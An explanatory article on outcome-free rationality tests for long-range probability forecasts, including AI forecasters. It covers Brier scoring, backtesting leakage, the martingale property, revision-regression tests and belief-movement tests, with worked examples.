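# Testing long-range AI forecasts for rationality before the outcomes are known

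## Why judge a forecast before its outcome is known?

A probability forecast gives the chance of a future event as a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.4 for a 40% chance that a certain country leaves a treaty by 2036. The usual way to judge a forecast is to wait and see what happens. But AI systems now produce forecasts in great numbers, including some about events a decade away, and waiting that long to judge them isn't much use. Economists, and more recently researchers who work on language models, have developed outcome-free tests, which check forecasts without using the outcomes of the events. These tests work because a rational forecaster's probabilities have to satisfy certain conditions whatever happens. A forecaster that breaks those conditions is probably making a mistake, and the tests can detect this before the outcome is known.

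### Scoring a forecast after the event

Once outcomes exist, the standard measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all its questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, the paper behind a widely used running test of AI forecasters, chose this score because it is strictly proper: a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds, and only by doing so. The algebra is short. If the event's probability is q, the expected score of a forecast f is

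q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero only when f equals q. The second term is the uncertainty in the event itself, which no choice of f can remove.

Calibration is a different standard. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen in a share p of cases, so that 30% of the events it gives a 30% chance come true. A calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster that gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Its Brier score is 0.21, and a forecaster that could somewhat distinguish wet days from dry ones would get a better score.

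Both measures need many outcomes. Suppose that each of many events has a true chance of 40%, and that one forecaster answers 40% while another answers 30%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by only 0.01 on average, but on a single question it is 0.13 better if the event happens and 0.07 worse if it doesn't. The average gap reaches twice its standard error only after nearly 400 independent questions. So even after waiting ten years for the outcome of a single forecast, we would learn very little about the forecaster.

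### Why waiting does not work for distant questions

A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and learning its outcome. For questions built from public data series, ForecastBench collects forecasts at eight horizons, from 7 to 3,650 days. Its first round, in 2024, covered 17 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ten-year forecasts from that round can't be scored until 2034. OpenAI and Anthropic have already replaced both models several times, so the scores will come too late to help anyone choose or improve a system.

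Systems can disappear much faster than that. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) could not include another group's forecasters from the same year in their comparison, because the programming interfaces those forecasters ran on were no longer available. To avoid waiting for outcomes, they published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. The checks compare a forecaster's answers with one another, so they give a result the same day.

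One stopgap is to score forecasts against other forecasts. Until a prediction-market question resolves, Karger and colleagues measure the squared distance between a system's forecast and the crowd's latest probability. This is reasonable over a few weeks, since crowds tend to move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. When the outcome is nine years away, there is less reason to use the crowd's forecast in its place, and a system would lose points for being right where the crowd was wrong.

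### Backtesting

The more common shortcut is backtesting, in which researchers ask a system about past events as if from an earlier date and score the answers at once. It is difficult to keep the outcomes from leaking into the test. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe several ways this can happen. Sometimes the answer can be inferred from the question itself. Suppose a backtest in 2025 includes a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the question already has an answer in 2025, the answer must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had this kind of flaw, as did at least 10% in another.

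Search tools also leak later information into backtests. Many forecasting systems read news before they answer, and in a backtest their searches should return only pages from before the chosen date. Search engines filter by date poorly, partly because site owners update pages without changing the date on them. The ranking of results can also reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

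The main weakness of backtesting is that the model may remember the outcome. A language model learns from text written up to its training cutoff, and text written after an event tends to report what happened. A model that reads a 2021 statement by the US central bank's rate-setting committee may already have learned from later text that inflation rose in 2022. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), which gives this example, compared modern models with models trained only on text from before a fixed date. When given only a date and asked about economic growth, most of the modern models recalled which years had been strong. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tracked a measure of memorisation over time for Llama-3.3-70B. The measure was clearly positive up to the model's training cutoff in December 2023 and fell to about zero in the following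 year.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff is not a valid test of whether it remembers the answers. They ran this test on five leading models using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer, yet the test still flagged four of the five. Models legitimately know more about the period close to their cutoff, so their scores decline with distance from it, just as they would if earlier answers had leaked. Zhang and Stadie prove that the two cannot be told apart from forecasts and outcomes alone, however many questions a backtest contains.

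Even a partial memory of the answer can distort a model's score greatly. If memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from what it would otherwise have been to the true outcome, the error is multiplied by (1 − w) and the Brier score by (1 − w)². Moving the forecast halfway therefore lowers the Brier score by 75%.

Backtests can still be useful. Zhang and Stadie recover usable estimates by using outside information, such as a second model that cannot have seen the answers. When they applied their methods to current forecasting models, they found one clear sign of leakage, at the December 2025 cutoff of GPT-5.5. But their remedies suit questions that resolve within months. To backtest a ten-year forecast that came due in 2026 without leakage, researchers would need a model trained on nothing later than 2016, which would be far too outdated to stand in for the model people want to use.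 Asking a current model only about events after its cutoff avoids leakage, but then the forecast horizon can be no longer than the time the model has existed.

### How well AI forecasters do on short questions

On questions that resolve quickly, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, published its latest comparison in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people who have consistently done well in forecasting tournaments. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. For the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction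 markets.

The human evidence in this comparison is limited. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those answers. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent reanalysis, counts only 57 resolved market questions behind their score. On 11 August that score was 75.6, against 76.6 for the top AI system, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price that the benchmark supplies alongside each question. After correction for the number of tests, 442 did worse than the price and none did demonstrably better. The benchmark's own baseline runs scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is a reason for caution about distant questions, since many of them have no active market.

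A contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, which used new human forecasts, also suggests parity between AI and human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

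Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that we don't yet know how far this skill carries over to other kinds of question. In one of his examples, leading human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, that year, and AI did solve one. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out in April 2026 that the benchmark's resolved questions skew towards the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, but a benchmark that began in 2024 can't yet have five-year results.

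### The martingale property

Before the outcome is known, a tester can already see how forecasts change. Fixed-event forecasts are forecasts of one event made at successive dates before it. The change from one forecast to the next is a revision, and a forecaster's full sequence of forecasts for one event is its revision path. The forecaster's information set at each date is all the information it has at that time.

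The condition a rational revision path has to meet comes from the fact that an average of group averages, weighted by the size of the groups, is the overall average. For example, if 60 pupils in one class average 10 points on a test and 40 pupils in another average 15, the average for all 100 pupils is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12.

Now let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and write I(t) for the information set at time t. The rational forecast is the average value of Y given what the forecaster knows, p(t) = E[Y | I(t)]. A year later the forecaster knows more, has forgotten nothing, and gives p(t+1) = E[Y | I(t+1)]. Seen from time t, that later forecast is still uncertain, because it depends on news that has not arrived. Averaging it over all the news that might arrive gives

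E[p(t+1) | I(t)] = E[ E[Y | I(t+1)] | I(t) ] = E[Y | I(t)] = p(t).

The middle step repeats the school calculation. Each possible piece of news corresponds to a class, its probability to the size of the class, and next year's forecast given that news to the class average. The average of the next forecast, given what is known now, therefore equals the present forecast. This is called the martingale property. It means that the expected revision is zero, and that nothing known now, including the forecaster's own past forecasts, can predict whether the next revision will be above or below zero on average. Statistical tests of revisions check for violations of this property.

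For example, suppose an event has a constant hazard of 5%, meaning that each year it has a 5% chance of happening if it has not happened already. The chance that it does not happen within ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, so the forecast that it will happen in that time is 40.1%. After one year, either the event has happened and the forecast is 100%, or nine years remain and the forecast is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37.0%.

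| First year | Chance | Forecast afterwards | Chance × forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 5% | 100% | 5.0% |
| Event does not happen | 95% | 37.0% | 35.1% |
| Average | | | 40.1% |

The average of next year's possible forecasts equals today's forecast, 40.1%. The forecast will almost certainly drop by about 3 points, but the small chance of a 60-point jump balances that. If the quiet years continue, the forecast falls to 33.7% after two years, 22.6% after five, and 5% with one year left. The arithmetic requires this steady decline, though someone who saw only this path might accuse the forecaster of being slow to give up. Staying at 40.1% after the first quiet year would be a mistake, because the average of next year's possible forecasts would then be 43.1%, 3 points above today's.

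### Coherence, rational revision and accuracy

The martingale property is distinct from coherence and accuracy, though the three are easy to confuse. A set of probabilities given at one time is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. For example, a candidate cannot be more likely to win an election by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1% (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*). Checks on logically related questions look for such contradictions and need only a single day's answers. Accuracy is how close a forecast is to what happens.

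A forecaster can be fairly accurate without being coherent. Yuan and colleagues studied a system built on GPT-5.1 with a news search. Its Brier score on ForecastBench was 0.152, much better than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, but its answers to related questions often contradicted each other. Removing the contradictions did not reliably improve accuracy. When a language model without special training reconciled the answers, it removed every contradiction the researchers measured, but the Brier score got 4% worse. Mechanically adjusting the answers to make them coherent also removed all the measured contradictions, and improved the score by about 3%.

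Coherence also does not guarantee that a forecaster revises rationally. A forecaster might give 40% to an event and 60% to its opposite on Monday, 70% and 30% on Tuesday, and 40% and 60% again on Wednesday, all without any news. Each day's answers are coherent, so the fault shows only when we compare the answers across days.

A forecaster can be coherent, revise its forecasts exactly as the martingale property requires under its own probabilities, and still be wrong. Suppose a second forecaster believes the hazard in the ten-year example is 1%. Its forecast is 9.6% at the start and 8.6% after a quiet year. Weighted by its own probabilities, its possible forecasts after one year average to 9.6%, just as the first forecaster's average to 40.1%. They cannot both be right about the hazard, and their arithmetic does not show which is mistaken.

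Actual revisions can show more than the arithmetic does, because the martingale property averages revisions using the forecaster's own probabilities, while a tester averages the revisions that really occur. If a forecaster assumes a hazard of 5% a year for many similar events and the true hazard is 2%, its forecasts will fall by an average of 1.9 percentage points in the first year, even including the few that jump to 100% because the event happens.

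## Can a forecaster's next revision be predicted from its past forecasts?

Under the martingale property, nothing a rational forecaster knows today can predict its next revision. A tester rarely knows everything the forecaster knew, but can always check its past forecasts. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) based a test on those past forecasts, calling forecasts weakly efficient if the forecaster's past revisions predict neither its later revisions nor its final error. The term comes from finance, where an efficient price already reflects the available information.

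### Nordhaus's two propositions

As before, p(t) is the forecast and Y is the outcome. The latest revision is r(t) = p(t) − p(t−1), and the forecast error is Y − p(t).

Nordhaus's first proposition is that a rational forecaster's error averages zero whatever its past revisions were. If outcomes tended to exceed the forecast after an upward revision, the forecaster should have raised the forecast further.

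The second proposition is the martingale property applied to past revisions: they do not predict the next one. Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, a Bank of England study, derive this from the proposition about errors. In short form, the next revision is the difference between two errors:

r(t+1) = [Y − p(t)] − [Y − p(t+1)].

Both errors average zero given the revisions up to time t, so their difference does too. The outcome Y cancels out of that difference, so the test can be run without it.

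The test fits a straight line to pairs of successive revisions:

r(t+1) = a + b × r(t) + an unpredictable remainder.

The intercept *a* measures any steady drift in the forecasts, and the slope *b* measures how much of its last revision the forecaster tends to repeat. For a rational forecaster, both are zero. If *b* is 0.3, a forecaster that has just raised its forecast by 10 points will raise it by another 3 on average, and it should have included those 3 points the first time. If past revisions predict the next one, the forecaster has failed to use information it certainly had, so the tester doesn't need to know what else it had read.

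Each event must have at least three forecasts, because it takes three to produce two revisions. A forecaster that answers questions about 2036 every month could therefore first be tested after two months.

### A slow path and an overreacting path

Suppose three forecasters all give an event a 40% chance in January. News then arrives that justifies 60%, and nothing else happens until May.

| Forecaster | January | February | March | April | May |
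|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Slow | 40% | 50% | 55% | 57.5% | 58.75% |
| Overreacting | 40% | 70% | 55% | 62.5% | 58.75% |

The slow forecaster closes half of the remaining gap each month. Its revisions are 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points, each half the one before, so the slope b is 0.5. The overreacting forecaster overshoots and then overcorrects. Its revisions are +30, −15, +7.5 and −3.75, so b is −0.5. Economists usually read a positive b as a sign that the forecaster absorbs news too slowly, which they call smoothing, and a negative b as a sign that it overreacts.

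Real forecasters get fresh news every month, which hides these patterns in any single path, so the patterns show up only as an average over many revisions. Bakhshi and colleagues point out that a rational path should look spiky. A smooth path suggests that the forecaster knew where the forecast was heading and was slow to move it there, even though the path may look more careful.

### Early evidence of slow revision

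The first large applications found smoothing. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, examined about 1,200 adjustments that four major forecasters and the consensus forecast made between 1978 and 1982. The forecasters processed new information slowly, as they would if they disliked large, rapid changes. They may have disliked big revisions because making one looks like admitting that the last forecast was wrong.

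Nordhaus then tested forecasts of the wider economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 tests. If the forecasts had been efficient, about half of the correlations would have been negative. The tests were probably not independent, since forecasters who follow the same economy respond to the same news, but 50 positive correlations out of 51 are still hard to attribute to chance.

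### Pooling events that have few forecasts

A single event rarely supplies enough revisions for a useful test. Five forecasts give four revisions, and so three pairs of successive revisions. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, showed how to get a more powerful test by pooling the pairs from many events in one regression with a common slope. If the true slope is zero, the standard error of the estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of pairs. With three pairs, it is about 0.58, too large to distinguish a slope of 0.3 from zero. Forty such events give 120 pairs and a standard error of about 0.09, so a slope of 0.3 would be more than three standard errors from zero.

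Pooling assumes that one slope fits every event, so a few badly forecast events can make the whole set fail the test. Pooling also overstates the evidence when the same news affects several events. If the exchange rate falls, for example, a forecaster may raise its inflation forecasts for this year and next year at once. Both revisions reflect one piece of news, but an ordinary regression treats them as independent.

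Bakhshi and colleagues had to allow for shared news when they tested UK inflation forecasts. They used Merrill Lynch's monthly survey of about 70 fund managers, taking the average forecast for seven year-end inflation rates from December 1994 to December 2000, with about 23 forecasts for each. The pooled slope was −0.06 on the latest revision and −0.13 on the one before. The standard errors were 0.09 when all the revisions were treated as independent and 0.13 after allowing for shared news. That change raised the p-value of the joint test for drift and predictable revisions from below 0.01, a clear rejection of rationality, to 0.17.

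The forecasts drifted down by a few hundredths of a percentage point a month because the fund managers usually started too high. Bakhshi and colleagues don't treat this as proof of irrationality. Britain had changed how it controlled inflation after leaving the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, and sensible people may have needed several years to learn what inflation the new regime would deliver. Because all seven events share this episode, they can't show whether the fund managers were irrational or still learning.

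An AI system can forecast thousands of events, which solves the shortage of revisions but makes shared news a bigger problem. One report on interest rates could change hundreds of its forecasts on the same day.

### Individual forecasters and survey averages

Lahiri and Zhao (2020), in *The Nordhaus Test with Many Zeros*, used a much larger record of 33,589 observations from 72 forecasters in the Blue Chip survey, from January 1985 to February 2020. The survey asks professional forecasters every month about US growth, inflation and unemployment in the current and following calendar years.

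Many forecasts did not change from month to month. For growth, 37% of revisions were exactly zero, and the share was as high as 80% at short horizons. Some forecasters may have ignored the news, but others may have made revisions too small to show up in the survey. It records answers to the nearest 0.1 percentage point, so a revision of 0.03 points would usually appear as zero. Lahiri and Zhao therefore treated the zeros as censored, meaning that the true revision is known only to lie in a narrow band around zero. They estimated the slope from the likelihood of the nonzero revisions and the probability that the censored ones fell inside that band.

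| Slope on the previous revision | Growth | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, standard test | −0.024 | −0.059 | −0.107 |
| Individuals, zeros treated as censored | −0.025 | −0.072 | −0.103 |
| Individuals, changed forecasts only | −0.034 | −0.096 | −0.222 |
| Average of all forecasters | +0.417 | +0.605 | +0.396 |

Treating the zeros as censored made little difference. All the individual slopes are negative and statistically significant, which is usually read as overreaction, but they are tiny. After a forecaster raises its unemployment forecast by half a point, the standard test predicts that it will lower the forecast by about 0.05 points the next month, half the smallest change the survey can record. Forecasters who had changed their forecasts that month were no more accurate than the whole group, so an unchanged forecast was not a sign of a poor forecaster.

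Lahiri and Zhao's results vary by horizon, although they call the overreaction pervasive. Of the 66 slopes they report, covering 22 horizons and three variables, 38 are negative and 28 are positive. All seven slopes for growth forecasts made 9 to 15 months ahead are positive, which would normally mean underreaction. A forecaster's slope at one horizon may therefore be a poor guide to its slope at another, and none of these forecasts extended more than two years ahead.

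The large positive slopes in the bottom row come from the same forecasters. An average forecast can move slowly even if no individual forecast does, because forecasters take in the same news in different months. Earlier estimates from the Consensus Economics survey, collected in *Analyzing Fixed-event Forecast Revisions* (Franses, Chang and McAleer, 2011), show a similar gap. The slopes for growth averaged 0.309 in a study of pooled forecasts for twelve countries, but only 0.089 in a study of individual forecasters in the G7 countries. The UK fund managers' average forecast, however, showed no smoothing.

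Averaging doesn't explain every positive slope. In the same review, the US Department of Agriculture's crop forecasts, which come from a single institution, have average slopes of 0.396 for corn and 0.212 for soybeans. *Evaluating the Efficiency of the FOMC's New Economic Projections* (Arai, 2014) tested the projections that US central bank policymakers have published since 2007. The inflation projections generally passed, but the unemployment projections often failed because their revisions were strongly correlated over time.

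### Why the sign does not identify the mistake

A slope that differs from zero shows that revisions are predictable. Chang, de Bruijn and colleagues (2013) argue in *Analyzing Fixed-Event Forecast Revisions* that the slope's sign alone can't show whether the forecaster reacts too slowly or overreacts.

They treat each forecast as the sum of a statistical model's answer and the forecaster's intuition, v(t). If the model is sound, its answer changes only when news arrives. A revision is then

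r(t+1) = news + v(t+1) − v(t).

The intuition v(t) enters this revision with a minus sign, but it entered the previous revision, r(t), with a plus sign. Suppose that intuition is pure noise, drawn afresh each month and unrelated to the news. Whatever noise pushed the forecast up last month disappears this month, so an increase tends to precede a decrease. The slope is

b = −(variance of noise) / (variance of news + 2 × variance of noise).

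If there is no news, b is −0.5, and if there is some, b lies between −0.5 and zero. The forecaster would appear to overreact to news, though its intuition is unrelated to the news.

This formula also shows how much noise it would take to produce a given slope. If fresh noise is the only fault, its share of the variance of revisions is twice the size of the slope. For unemployment in the Blue Chip survey, that share is about 21%, which is plausible when individuals adjust their forecasts by judgement. Clements's slope estimates for growth forecasts from Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research averaged −0.414. Noise alone could explain that only if it made up 83% of the variance, so something else probably contributed.

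Intuition may also persist from month to month. If there is no model and each month's intuition has a correlation of ρ with the last, Chang and colleagues show that b = −(1 − ρ)/2. A correlation of 0.9 gives a slope of only −0.05. As ρ approaches 1, the forecaster's opinion comes to wander at random, with no tendency to return to its old level, and the slope approaches zero. At that limit, the forecaster would pass the test without having looked at any news.

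A forecaster can have a negative slope even while it underreacts. Suppose that news typically changes the justified forecast by 10 points a month. The forecaster makes only 80% of each change and never catches up, and it adds fresh noise of about 2 points each month. Later revisions don't make up the missing 20%, but they do reverse the noise, so b is about −0.06. That is close to the Blue Chip figure for inflation, and the usual interpretation would be that this forecaster overreacts.

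A positive slope is also ambiguous, because both underreaction and overreaction can produce it. If news justifies moving from 40% to 60%, a slow forecaster might go to 50% and then 60%. Another might go straight to 60% and then overreact by extrapolating from its own revision and moving to 70%.

To separate these cases, Chang and colleagues propose fitting a statistical model to the variable's history, using it to estimate the news in each period, and then measuring how the rest of the forecast responds to that news. This is feasible for inflation, which has a long history, but it would be much harder for a one-off event, such as a country leaving a treaty by 2036, because there are no past values from which to estimate the news.

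### Predicting revisions from outside information

A forecaster may use its own past forecasts well and still ignore important information that was available to it. Strong efficiency requires that no information available when the forecaster made its earlier forecast can predict the revision. Boero, Smith and Wallis (2008), in *Here Is the News*, explain that this is harder to test because outsiders don't know the forecaster's full information set and can only try a few candidate predictors. The forecaster fails if any of them predicts the revision, but if none does, an untested one still could. Another candidate is the forecast's present level, which researchers have used with language models.

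The choice of predictor can change which forecasters pass the test. Boero and colleagues studied the Bank of England's quarterly survey of outside forecasters from 1996 to 2005, and tested whether the latest published change in inflation or growth predicted the next revision. Two of the 19 regular respondents failed the test for inflation, and two failed it for growth. With industrial production as the predictor instead of growth, one of those last two passed, but four other forecasters failed.

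A market price is an attractive predictor because it summarises what many people know. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, used prices from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events. Each day Kalshi lists bets on the next day's high temperature in various cities, and Crosier calculated the market's average forecast from their prices. He compared it with the National Blend of Models, a public forecast from the US National Weather Service that changes hourly. The data cover 7,590 city-days across seven cities, up to August 2026.

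Crosier measured the gap between the market's forecast and the public forecast just before each update to the public forecast. For every 1°F that the market's forecast was higher, the update raised the public forecast by 0.042°F on average. With 112,491 observations, this slope was nearly 16 standard errors from zero. It was positive in all seven cities, ranging from 0.035 in Chicago and Philadelphia to 0.079 in Miami. The hourly effect is small, but by the final bulletin the public forecast had closed about 15% of its gap to the market.

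The market moved much less in response to the public forecast. A typical disagreement of 1.49°F moved the public forecast by 0.063°F, while a typical revision of 0.43°F to the public forecast moved the market by 0.016°F, about a quarter as far. In Chicago, when the public forecast changed by 1°F, the market moved by 0.011°F in the 45 minutes before the announcement and by 0.007°F afterwards. Traders seem to have already known most of what the updates contained.

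The public forecast appears on both sides of this regression, so it can seem to follow the market even when the market adds no information. If the forecast dips for no good reason, its gap to the market widens, and when the dip reverses, the forecast appears to move toward the market. That revision would still be predictable. Here, though, the outcomes suggest that the market did have more information. At the end of its first hour of trading, its root-mean-square error was 2.44°F, compared with 2.70°F for the public forecast.

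At the final bulletin, the market was still 11% more accurate than the public forecast, and 85% of the original gap remained. The revisions therefore revealed only part of what the public forecast was missing. Testing revisions can detect information that a forecaster takes in late, but not information that it never takes in.

A similar test would suit long-range AI forecasts on questions that a market or another forecaster also covers. If a system's forecasts about 2036 kept drifting towards last month's market price, a tester could detect this well before 2036. The system may just not have been using market prices, and the public weather forecast was not designed to use them either. Users would still learn that they could improve the system's forecasts by taking the price into account.

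### Related tests that need outcomes

Nordhaus's proposition about errors leads to a different regression, of the forecast error on past revisions. Frydman, in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable*, describes a version that the economists Coibion and Gorodnichenko proposed in 2015 to compare theories of how people form expectations. These tests require a known outcome, because there is no way to calculate the error without one. The same is true of a third test that Bakhshi and colleagues ran, which checks whether errors get smaller as the event approaches.

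Comparing forecasts with outcomes can reveal faults that the revisions alone do not. The forecaster that makes only 80% of each justified change and adds a little noise has revisions with a slope of −0.06, which suggests overreaction. But regressing its errors (outcome minus forecast) on its latest revision would give a slope of about +0.17. This means the outcome tends to lie further in the direction of the last revision, so the forecaster should have moved more.

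Regressions of forecast errors on past revisions can also mislead if each event has its own constant. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, and each event has only one outcome, so the constant absorbs it completely. The regression then compares the forecast's level with its own recent changes, and a forecast that has just gone up is likely to be above its average for that event. Bakhshi and colleagues ran this regression on seven inflation events and found significant slopes of 0.48 and 0.38 on the two latest revisions, which they took as some evidence of inefficiency. With 23 forecasts per event, a perfectly rational forecaster would get slopes of about 0.45 and 0.40. When they used one constant for all seven events, which keeps the outcomes in the calculation, the slopes were 0.16 and 0.20, with standard errors above 0.3. The UK forecasts therefore offer little evidence of inefficiency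 on either test.

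## Do beliefs move more than the uncertainty they remove?

When evidence changes a rational forecaster's mind, it also leaves the forecaster more certain, on average, about whether the event will happen. A forecaster whose probabilities keep swinging without getting closer to 0% or 100% is probably reacting to uninformative news. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned this idea into a test that can be run before the outcome is known. They measured how much a forecaster's beliefs move and how much its uncertainty falls, and proved that the two are equal on average for a rational forecaster.

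### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Belief movement is the sum of the squared revisions along a revision path. Going from 40% to 60% adds 0.2² = 0.04, and going back to 40% adds another 0.04. The uncertainty in a forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90%, and zero at 0% or 100%. Uncertainty reduction is the uncertainty at the start of the path minus the uncertainty at the end. Unlike movement, it can be negative, because a forecaster can become less certain, for example by going from 10% to 40%.

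To see why the averages match, take a single revision from p to p′ and subtract uncertainty reduction from movement:

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)]
= 2p² − 2pp′ − p + p′
= (2p − 1)(p − p′).

The forecaster already knows p, so the first factor, 2p − 1, is fixed before any news arrives. The second factor averages zero given what the forecaster knows at that point, by the martingale property. Their product therefore also averages zero, so average movement equals average uncertainty reduction. Adding up the revisions extends the result to a path of any length. The proof holds whatever news arrives and however often, so a tester does not need to know what the forecaster read.

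For the ten-year event with a constant 5% hazard, the first year works out as follows.

| First year | Chance | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 5% | 0.3585 | 0.2403 |
| Event does not happen | 95% | 0.0010 | 0.0072 |
| Average | | 0.0189 | 0.0189 |

In a year when the event doesn't happen, the forecaster's uncertainty falls by about seven times as much as its beliefs move. In the rare year when the event happens, its beliefs move more than its uncertainty falls. Averaged over all years, the two amounts are equal.

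Some researchers add up movement and uncertainty reduction over both outcomes, the event happening and not happening. The two probabilities always move by the same amount in opposite directions, so this doubles both quantities, to 0.0377 each in the example, and leaves their ratio unchanged.

### Why the test needs many paths

Suppose a forecaster gives 50%, 60%, 50%, 60% and 50% in successive months. The squares of its four 10-point revisions add up to a movement of 0.04, but its uncertainty reduction is zero because it ends at 50%, where it began. Even a rational forecaster would follow this path if it happened to receive evidence for the event, then equally strong evidence against it, and then the same again.

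Augenblick and Rabin give a similar example. A forecaster starts at 50% and receives two pieces of evidence, each of which favors the true outcome three times out of four. With probability 3/8 the two conflict, and the forecast moves 25 points and comes back, for a movement of 0.125 and no uncertainty reduction. With probability 5/8 they agree, and the forecast ends at 90% or 10%, for a movement of 0.085 and an uncertainty reduction of 0.16. Movement and uncertainty reduction both average 0.1, but a tester who saw only a single case in which the evidence conflicted might wrongly conclude that the forecaster was erratic.

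A single path is strong evidence of a mistake only if it moves a great deal. For an event that starts at 50% and eventually resolves, a rational forecaster's total movement averages 0.25. Movement can exceed 5 at most 5% of the time, or the average would be higher than 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the true cutoff, the level a rational forecaster exceeds only 5% of the time, is no higher than about 2.07, and they estimate it at 1.31. A forecaster alternating between 50% and 60% would need 131 revisions to reach 1.31.

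No such cutoff exists for too little movement. If the event with the 5% hazard never happens, the forecast falls from 40.1% to zero over ten years. Its total movement is only 0.016, while uncertainty falls by 0.24. A rational forecaster will follow this path about 60% of the time.

The test therefore averages over many revisions. For each one, the tester subtracts uncertainty reduction from movement, then checks whether the average difference is further from zero than chance would explain, allowing for the fact that the same news can affect several events. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test only when total movement in the data is at least 3, because many tiny revisions can make its result misleading. They also report the ratio of average movement to average uncertainty reduction, which should be 1. A ratio of 1.2 means that beliefs moved 20% more than they should have, given the uncertainty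 they removed.

### Testing questions that are still open

For a rational forecaster, average movement equals average uncertainty reduction between any two dates, so a tester doesn't have to wait for the questions to resolve. A tester could put 2,000 questions about 2036 to an AI system in January, ask them again in February, and compare the answers. The lagged-revision regression would need a third round. The record can also have gaps, because a rational forecaster's monthly forecasts satisfy the same equality as its daily ones. Researchers have already run the test on language models.

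Distant forecasts usually move slowly, which is the main constraint. If all the questions resembled the event with the 5% hazard, reaching the recommended total movement of 3 would take about 160 questions with a year of revisions, or nearly 2,000 with a month of revisions.

Events that happen between the two dates must stay in the data, with a final forecast of 100%. If the tester dropped them, the 5% example would include only the years without the event, and a rational forecaster would appear to move only a seventh as much as it should.

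### How common biases affect the result

The expression (2p − 1)(p − p′) is positive when the next forecast moves in the direction of 50%, whether down from above or up from below. Excess movement therefore means that forecasts tend to drift back towards 50%, and too little movement means that they tend to drift away from it. When p is exactly 50%, the expression is zero whatever the next forecast is, so the test cannot detect a mistake in that revision.

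Augenblick and Rabin use this to study four common biases. They start from Bayes' rule, which tells a rational forecaster how far to revise. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The forecaster multiplies its old odds by the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times likelier that evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. A biased forecaster instead uses

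new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β.

A rational forecaster has α and β equal to 1. An α below 1 means the forecaster gives too little weight to what they already believed (base-rate neglect), and an α above 1 means they give it too much (confirmation bias). A β above 1 is overreaction, and a β below 1 is underreaction.

Suppose the correct starting forecast is 20%, and the forecaster then receives evidence that is four times as likely under one outcome as under the other. The evidence favours the event 32% of the time. In the table below, each biased forecaster has one exponent set to 2 or ½.

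| Forecaster | Forecast if evidence favours event | Forecast if it does not | Average movement | Average uncertainty reduction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 50% | 5.9% | 0.042 | 0.042 | 1.00 |
| Base-rate neglect | 66.7% | 11.1% | 0.075 | 0.022 | 3.45 |
| Overreaction | 80% | 1.5% | 0.138 | 0.098 | 1.40 |
| Underreaction | 33.3% | 11.1% | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.51 |
| Confirmation bias | 20% | 1.5% | 0.023 | 0.098 | 0.24 |

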